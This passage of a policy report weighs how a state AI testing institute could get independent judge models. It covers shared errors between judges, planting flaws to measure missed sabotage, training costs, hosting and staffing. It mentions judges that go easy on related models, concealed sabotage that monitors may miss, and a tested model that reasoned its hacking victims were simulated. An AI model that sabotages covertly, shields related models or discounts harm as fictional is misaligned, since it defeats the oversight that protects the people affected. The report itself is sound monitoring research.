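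An institute that downloads a model usually lacks such records, and a model's official history can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An institute therefore has to compare the errors of any model it might use as a judge with those of the models it will audit.

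### Ways to make judges more independent

Using a rival developer's model as the judge almost completely removes the risk of deliberate leniency. Anthropic could train its own judge to excuse faults in Claude, but OpenAI has no reason to train GPT to do so. A rival's model also lacks the bias towards closely related models. But it protects much less against faults that the whole industry overlooks, because frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors with each other as different Gemini models did.

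Different training data should do more, because it addresses a probable cause of the shared errors. This is the best argument from independence for a state-trained model, but nobody has published a comparison between a capable model trained on deliberately different data and the leading commercial models, so there is no figure for *r* to put into the formula. A model trained on such data would also have to be competent enough to be worth consulting.

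Planting known flaws among clean transcripts shows how often a judge misses a flaw and how often it raises a false alarm, though it doesn't make the judge more independent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimate of how often a model fails, instead of taking the judge's verdicts as true. In a simple version, if the judge catches a share *t* of the planted flaws and flags a share *f* of the clean transcripts, and *x* is the true share of faulty transcripts, then the share it flags overall is *tx* + *f*(1 − *x*).

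Suppose the judge catches 80% of planted flaws and wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts. In a real test, it flags 480 of 6,000 transcripts, or 8%. If it catches real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, 240 transcripts (4%) are faulty and the judge has missed 48 of them. But if real flaws are harder to spot and the judge catches only half of them, the same 480 flags imply 400 faulty transcripts, of which it has missed 200.

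Human reviewers bring the most different perspective. Using the same measure, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panels of nine models. But those people judged everyday sentences, and AI safety specialists who trained together and read the same papers might differ less from one another.

Kohli also cites a mathematical result by Dorner and colleagues on how much human work AI judges can save. If the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human-checked examples needed by more than half. An institute that needs 1,000 expert-graded transcripts for a reliable estimate would still need at least 500 with such a judge. Evaluator models will often be older than the models they audit, so institutes should plan for this limit. They should also have experts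 read some of the transcripts that every judge cleared, because unanimous agreement is weak evidence when judges share errors.

### Renting several models or owning one

Owning a model does not by itself make its judgements more statistically independent. An owned copy of Claude keeps any leniency towards other Claude models, and a model from an unrelated developer may still share most of its errors with frontier judge models. An institute that rents judge models from three rival developers is better protected against favouritism than one that owns a single model.

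Renting from several companies also protects against the loss of one supplier, but not against a government request that covers all of them, like the White House request that covered OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. That is a good reason to keep a downloaded model running alongside the rented ones, even if it is less accurate.

The best combination on present evidence is probably two rented frontier judges from different companies, one open-weight model that the institute has trained on human grading, and experts who read a random sample. But in the studies behind this, models answered quiz questions or chose between answers, and none had to find concealed sabotage. The correlations could be higher in that task if all models lack the same knowledge of it, or lower if catching sabotage depends on how each model happens to read a long transcript.

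An institute could test for independent judgement with planted flaws. It would first set every judge to the same false-alarm rate, then find the flaws that two rented judges both miss. If they both miss 12%, it would need to plant about 830 flaws to be left with 100. It would then count how many of these 100 are caught by a third rented judge, the open-weight model and any state-trained model. If the third rented judge catches 30 and the institute's own model catches 50, the institute's model adds more than renting another developer's model would. A sample of 100 is large enough to show a gap of 20 clearly, but not a gap of 10.

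The trial would have to include faults that arose naturally, since a planted flaw may not be one that the judge itself is prone to. The attacks in AISI's July 2026 tests are good material. An institute could show judges from each company Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that its victims were part of the simulation, and see which judges accept it. But accounts of the incident are now public, so later models may have learned the right answer from them. For future incidents, the institute should test all its judges on the transcripts before it publishes anything.

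## What the options cost in compute and staff

An institute could run a downloaded model, rent a couple of others as judges and test every major release for a few million pounds a year, plus staff salaries. Training a model near the frontier would cost a government billions of dollars, and the price rises every year.

### Training near the frontier

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

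*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into dollars by dividing them by the number that one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation. Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, utilisation of 15–35% for most of training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 30% utilisation, Grok 4 would have taken about 470 million chip-hours and cost between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion. The true cost may be higher, because chips are much less busy during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

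Developers rarely disclose such figures for newer models, so their cost has to be estimated from the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute for frontier training grows fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold. At those rates, the largest run seventeen months after Grok 4 would use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations and cost $4 billion to $8 billion. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on hardware depreciation and electricity for 45 models, had costs growing only 2.4-fold a year, which would give $2.4 billion to $5 billion. Both methods give a cost of several billion dollars, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

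The final training run is also the smaller part of the compute bill, because a developer first pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. A government that budgeted only for the final run would therefore cover between a tenth and a quarter of the compute it needed.

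Z.ai is a more hopeful comparison for a state than OpenAI. It spent $216 million on research compute between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and a year later its GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the frontier on AISI's hacking tests. A state might aim for the same position, since an evaluator model doesn't have to lead the field. But Z.ai's spending has presumably risen since, and would have reached about $750 million in the following year if it grew as fast as the cost of frontier training. Companies behind the frontier can also save money by training on the leading models' outputs. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A state laboratory that did this would give up much of its evaluator's independence.

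### What public bodies have trained

The best-documented public model is Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025. According to its technical paper, *Apertus*, it has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of openly available text in about 1,800 languages. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the training on Alps, the centre's supercomputer, which has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Training the larger model took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours, using up to 4,096 chips at a time. At the rents above, that much computing would cost $9 million to $18 million. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the total, including research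 into more specialised models, at over 10 million chip-hours.

Much of the work went into making a scientific supercomputer behave like an AI company's data centre. A bug in the operating system kept crashing the machines. Other scientists' jobs slowed the shared storage, which slowed the training. Faulty Nvidia software made the largest jobs almost certain to fail at the start. When researchers checked which websites had opted out of AI training, they generated so much traffic that it set off alarms at internet providers. Engineers from Nvidia and HPE, which supplied the hardware, helped with the repairs and are among the paper's 23 authors.

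Lockwood doubted that a government machine could finish training a very large model. The Swiss did finish training a model on one, and have since released EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, but their model is about a fourteenth of the size he had in mind. It is also less independent than its origins suggest, because the team filtered the fine-tuning examples with a classifier based on the Chinese model Qwen.

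Britain's nearest equivalent to Alps is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 chips of the same type, according to University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. What it could train follows from a short formula:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

If each of 5,400 chips has a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 35% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), together they perform roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations (5,400 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>).

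The peak speed is about right, but the Apertus training run suggests that 35% utilisation is slightly high. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token. Apertus has 70 billion weights, and its training reached 723 tokens a second on each chip at best, which is 3.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, or 31% of the chip's peak. Utilisation over the whole run was at most 29%, since training on 15 trillion tokens needed 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and 6 million chip-hours at full speed would have supplied 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. At 30% utilisation, Isambard-AI would manage about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months if nobody else used the machine.

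The table applies the same 30% to other projects.

| Training run | Chip-hours | Operations | Cost at $1.50–3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen Sovereign (planned) | 0.5 million | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $0.75–1.5 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | 6 million | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $9–18 million |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 11.7 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $17–35 million |
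| Grok 4 | 470 million | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $0.7–1.4 billion |

A 90-day training run on Isambard-AI would use compute on the scale of the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists among the early models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The British model would be better than GPT-4, because training methods have improved since 2023. But Isambard-AI would need about ten years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million chips comparable to Isambard-AI's and could in principle complete the same 90-day run in about eight hours.

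Lumen Sovereign, the first row in the table, is a coding model that the London startup Cosine is building on Isambard-AI. In April, the government awarded Cosine 500,000 chip-hours under its £500 million Sovereign AI programme, equivalent to about four days of the whole machine (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). Cosine calls the result Britain's first sovereign frontier model, although the company is enlarging an existing mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token, and training it further, according to its *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026). It aimed to finish by late 2026.

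This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, and about two-thirds of the compute is for uses other than software engineering, including adversarial security testing, which an institute might want. But Cosine's announcement doesn't name the model it builds on. If the starting weights came from a foreign company, much of the model's behaviour did too. That would matter a great deal to an institute that wanted an independent judge, though BT and HSBC, which are among the institutions advising on the project, may care little as long as the model runs in Britain. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institutions have so far signed memoranda of understanding, so their interest doesn't guarantee Cosine the income to train a successor.

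Governments are planning larger public computers. The British government's £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chips, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. If all £750 million went to the supercomputer, it would buy about 20,000 current chips, assuming $50,000 for each chip and its share of the servers and building. In 90 days those chips could do around 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. By the same calculation, Solstice could match Grok 4's total in about 90 days. The American government could therefore train a model on the scale of the mid-2025 frontier if it gave up about three months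 of other scientific work on Solstice.

The £750 million of public money, roughly $1 billion, is still small compared with industry spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, £750 million would have covered about nine days of its spending.

### Hosting and tuning a downloaded model

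Someone else has already paid to train an open-weight model, so the institute pays only to run it. A model with a trillion weights, the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, fills a terabyte of memory when stored at one byte per weight, and it needs more memory for the text it is processing. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips hold 1.1 terabytes, which leaves too little room for that text, so the institute would use 16. Running them all year takes 140,000 chip-hours, or $210,000 to $420,000 at the rents above. Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work in that time.

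One such copy could read all 6,390 hacking transcripts that AISI analysed in about six hours, even if each were as long as a novel, say 130,000 tokens. This assumes a model like Kimi, which uses about 32 billion of its weights for any one token and needs about two operations per weight to read it. At 30% utilisation, 16 chips could read about 74,000 tokens a second. The six-hour figure uses half that rate because long texts take extra work.

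Writing is slower than reading because the model produces tokens one at a time. An audit like those in *AuditBench*, with up to 4,770 turns per model, might require writing 5 million tokens. At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second across many simultaneous conversations, that takes about 40 minutes.

The institute would need extra copies to run the old frozen evaluator alongside the new one it was checking, and to keep a live monitor from being delayed by a queue of transcripts. It would also need chips for fine-tuning. Four copies would take 64 chips and cost $0.8 million to $1.7 million a year, of which a week of fine-tuning on all 64 would account for about $30,000. This would use just over 1% of Isambard-AI. AISI already has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute, so it may not have to rent any chips.

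Buying chips might be cheaper than renting them. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* argued that renting from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft costs significantly more in the long run. Owning suits an evaluator that runs all day better than a training cluster that sits idle between projects. Owned chips also become outdated quickly, because the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI. Privacy may be the deciding factor for a testing institute, because renting a server puts its work back on a company's machines.

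These estimates are for a model that anyone can download. A copy of a company's unpublished weights would run on the same chips, but it would need guards, vetted staff and a closed network, which could easily cost more than the computers.

### Paying by the test

An institute that relies on access rights and rented tools pays mostly for tokens, and one attempt at a task costs little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that when models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the institute's hacking tasks, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The security company Irregular, which ran its own tasks alongside AISI's, paid from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

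The expense comes from the number of attempts. A single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a model can do a task, so an institute with 200 tasks might run each one ten times. At $10 an attempt, that would cost $20,000 for one model, or $600,000 a year for 30 models.

Stopping attempts early saves money but makes the results misleading. AISI warned in July 2026 that tests with small budgets understate what models can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task scores zero, the same as one that couldn't start it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably do hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could do tasks that take about 14 hours. About 8% of tasks needed more than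 10 million tokens, and no model finished The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with less than 30 million.

Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so tests with a small budget most understate the abilities of the newest models, which are the most important to evaluate. Small budgets also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

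AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate, so finding the limit of a model's ability gets expensive. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or 650 million tokens per attempt, which is 13 times as many. AISI also mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. If every attempt in the example above needed a billion, the yearly cost for 30 models would rise from $600,000 to $12 million, about a seventh of AISI's budget.

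An institute doesn't have to run long attempts on every test. On a set of medical questions, all the models stopped improving within the usual compute budget, and AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can with code. Testers can also check whether the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, and run longer attempts only if it is. Predicting the results of long attempts from short ones would save more compute, but AISI still lists this as an open question.

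For now, building the test usually costs more than running it. AISI spent five months building its hardest network, and the two Astra models' 23 completed attacks on it cost about $7,000 at the median prices.

### The people

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of a government department but describes itself as a startup inside the government, and it has hired experienced leaders. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

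AISI adds a technical allowance to civil service salaries so that it can pay more. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000, which is very good pay for a British official. Anthropic was then advertising research posts at well over $300,000, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary.

If AISI paid each of 100 technical staff £240,000, about what those adverts offered, salaries would come to £24 million, or 36% of its budget. AISI would have to cut other spending, but a rich country could afford the total. A government would find it harder to justify paying testers several times what their colleagues in other departments earn, and it can't offer them shares in a company whose value might double.

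A public institute can offer researchers early access to every major developer's models and some influence over what governments do about them. Some researchers will accept lower pay for that, at least for a few years. The offer is much less attractive if the access is uncertain, so a dispute like the one in September 2026 could cause AISI to lose staff as well as test results.

The American centre has roughly $11 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. At an assumed $200,000 per person, including pensions and offices, that pays for about 55 people and leaves nothing for compute. The centre has lost two directors in a year, and President Trump plans to freeze most federal workers' pay in 2027. Government Executive reports that unions expect the freeze to worsen recruitment and retention.

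The options also need different kinds of people. To train Apertus, the Swiss needed engineers who could repair graphics drivers and network software at scale, and few such engineers work outside the AI companies and their suppliers. A handful of good engineers could host a downloaded model. Testing takes people who can think like attackers, or who know enough biology or machine learning to recognise a dangerous answer. If Britain started a state model with AISI's existing staff, it would take them away from the testing the model was meant to support.

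### Falling prices and a moving frontier

Advocates of public AI can answer that all this will soon be cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the full analysis, which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

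Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared the posted prices of more than 3,000 models. The price of a given model hardly changed, and prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. The buyer's cost per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and use more tokens. The rate of decline also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

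Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score, while Zhu priced the models on sale, which keep improving and writing longer answers. An evaluator's spending could follow either pattern, depending on the job. An institute that is content with last year's ability at playing an ordinary user or grading against a clear rubric can expect its bill for those jobs to fall sharply. Catching concealed sabotage by the newest model gets harder as the models being tested improve, which happens every few months. For that job the institute has to keep buying recent models, and its bill may not fall at all.

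Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make testing cheaper. AISI points out that as prices fall, more people can afford to run a model for longer. If criminals can buy a billion tokens for what 50 million used to cost, a test that stops at 50 million no longer represents what they could do.

Falling prices help the government least with training. Chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year, so with constant spending a government could do about 1.5 times as many operations each year as the year before. Frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, so the government's runs would shrink relative to them by a factor of more than three annually. A run on Isambard-AI is about 1/400 the estimated size of today's largest run, and a year from now the same money would buy about 1/1,400 of the largest run at that time. Better training methods would also help the government, but the companies discover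 most of them and use them first.

Hosting avoids this problem as long as companies keep publishing strong open-weight models, because the companies pay to keep up with the frontier and the institute gets the models free. Since they could stop publishing at any time, a government might reasonably spend something on keeping the ability to train its own models. A project the size of Apertus would be a fairly cheap way to do that, but it would produce a much weaker model than the ones it replaced.

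### Sharing the bill

Several governments want the same things and could share the costs, as IPPR suggests for middle powers generally. A shared training run would probably still fall short of the frontier. If ten countries each contributed £66 million, as much as Britain spends on AISI, they would have about $880 million. If they spent 10–23% of that on the final run, as the companies Denain and Wu studied did, they could afford between 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Grok 4 took at least five times as many, and this estimate assumes that the countries spend nothing on staff.

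Sharing a site could save more than sharing a model. Powering a 100-megawatt data centre for a year costs £226.5 million in Britain, £156.3 million in France and £67 million in Sweden, according to estimates by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, quoted in Computer Weekly. Moving a 5-megawatt machine, about the size of Isambard-AI, from Britain to Sweden would save about £8 million a year, enough to pay 50 of AISI's best-paid staff. But the British partners would then depend on Swedish law and power, a milder form of the dependence they wanted to avoid.

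Tests are the easiest thing to share. AISI already gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations, and an ally with a copy of AISI's hardest simulated network would save five months of work. But a secret test is more likely to leak when more institutes hold it, and developers might then train on it, so allies would have to trust one another's security.

The partners would do better to each run a different evaluator model, since sharing one would mean sharing its errors. Hosting costs each of them only about a million dollars a year, and they could exchange verdicts on the same transcripts. One of them could run Apertus, whose makers document its training data. The 70-billion-parameter version fits on one or two chips, so it would cost almost nothing to test how far its errors overlap with those of commercial models. Apertus is probably too weak to catch careful sabotage,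 but the trial would help show whether a state-trained model can be a more independent judge.

If allies trained a model together, dividing it afterwards would be simple because each could keep a complete copy of the weights. A partner that left could keep using its copy but would lose its share of the computer used to train the next model. The agreement would also need to cover the staff and training records, because a government with only the weights would be little better off than if it had downloaded a publicly available model.
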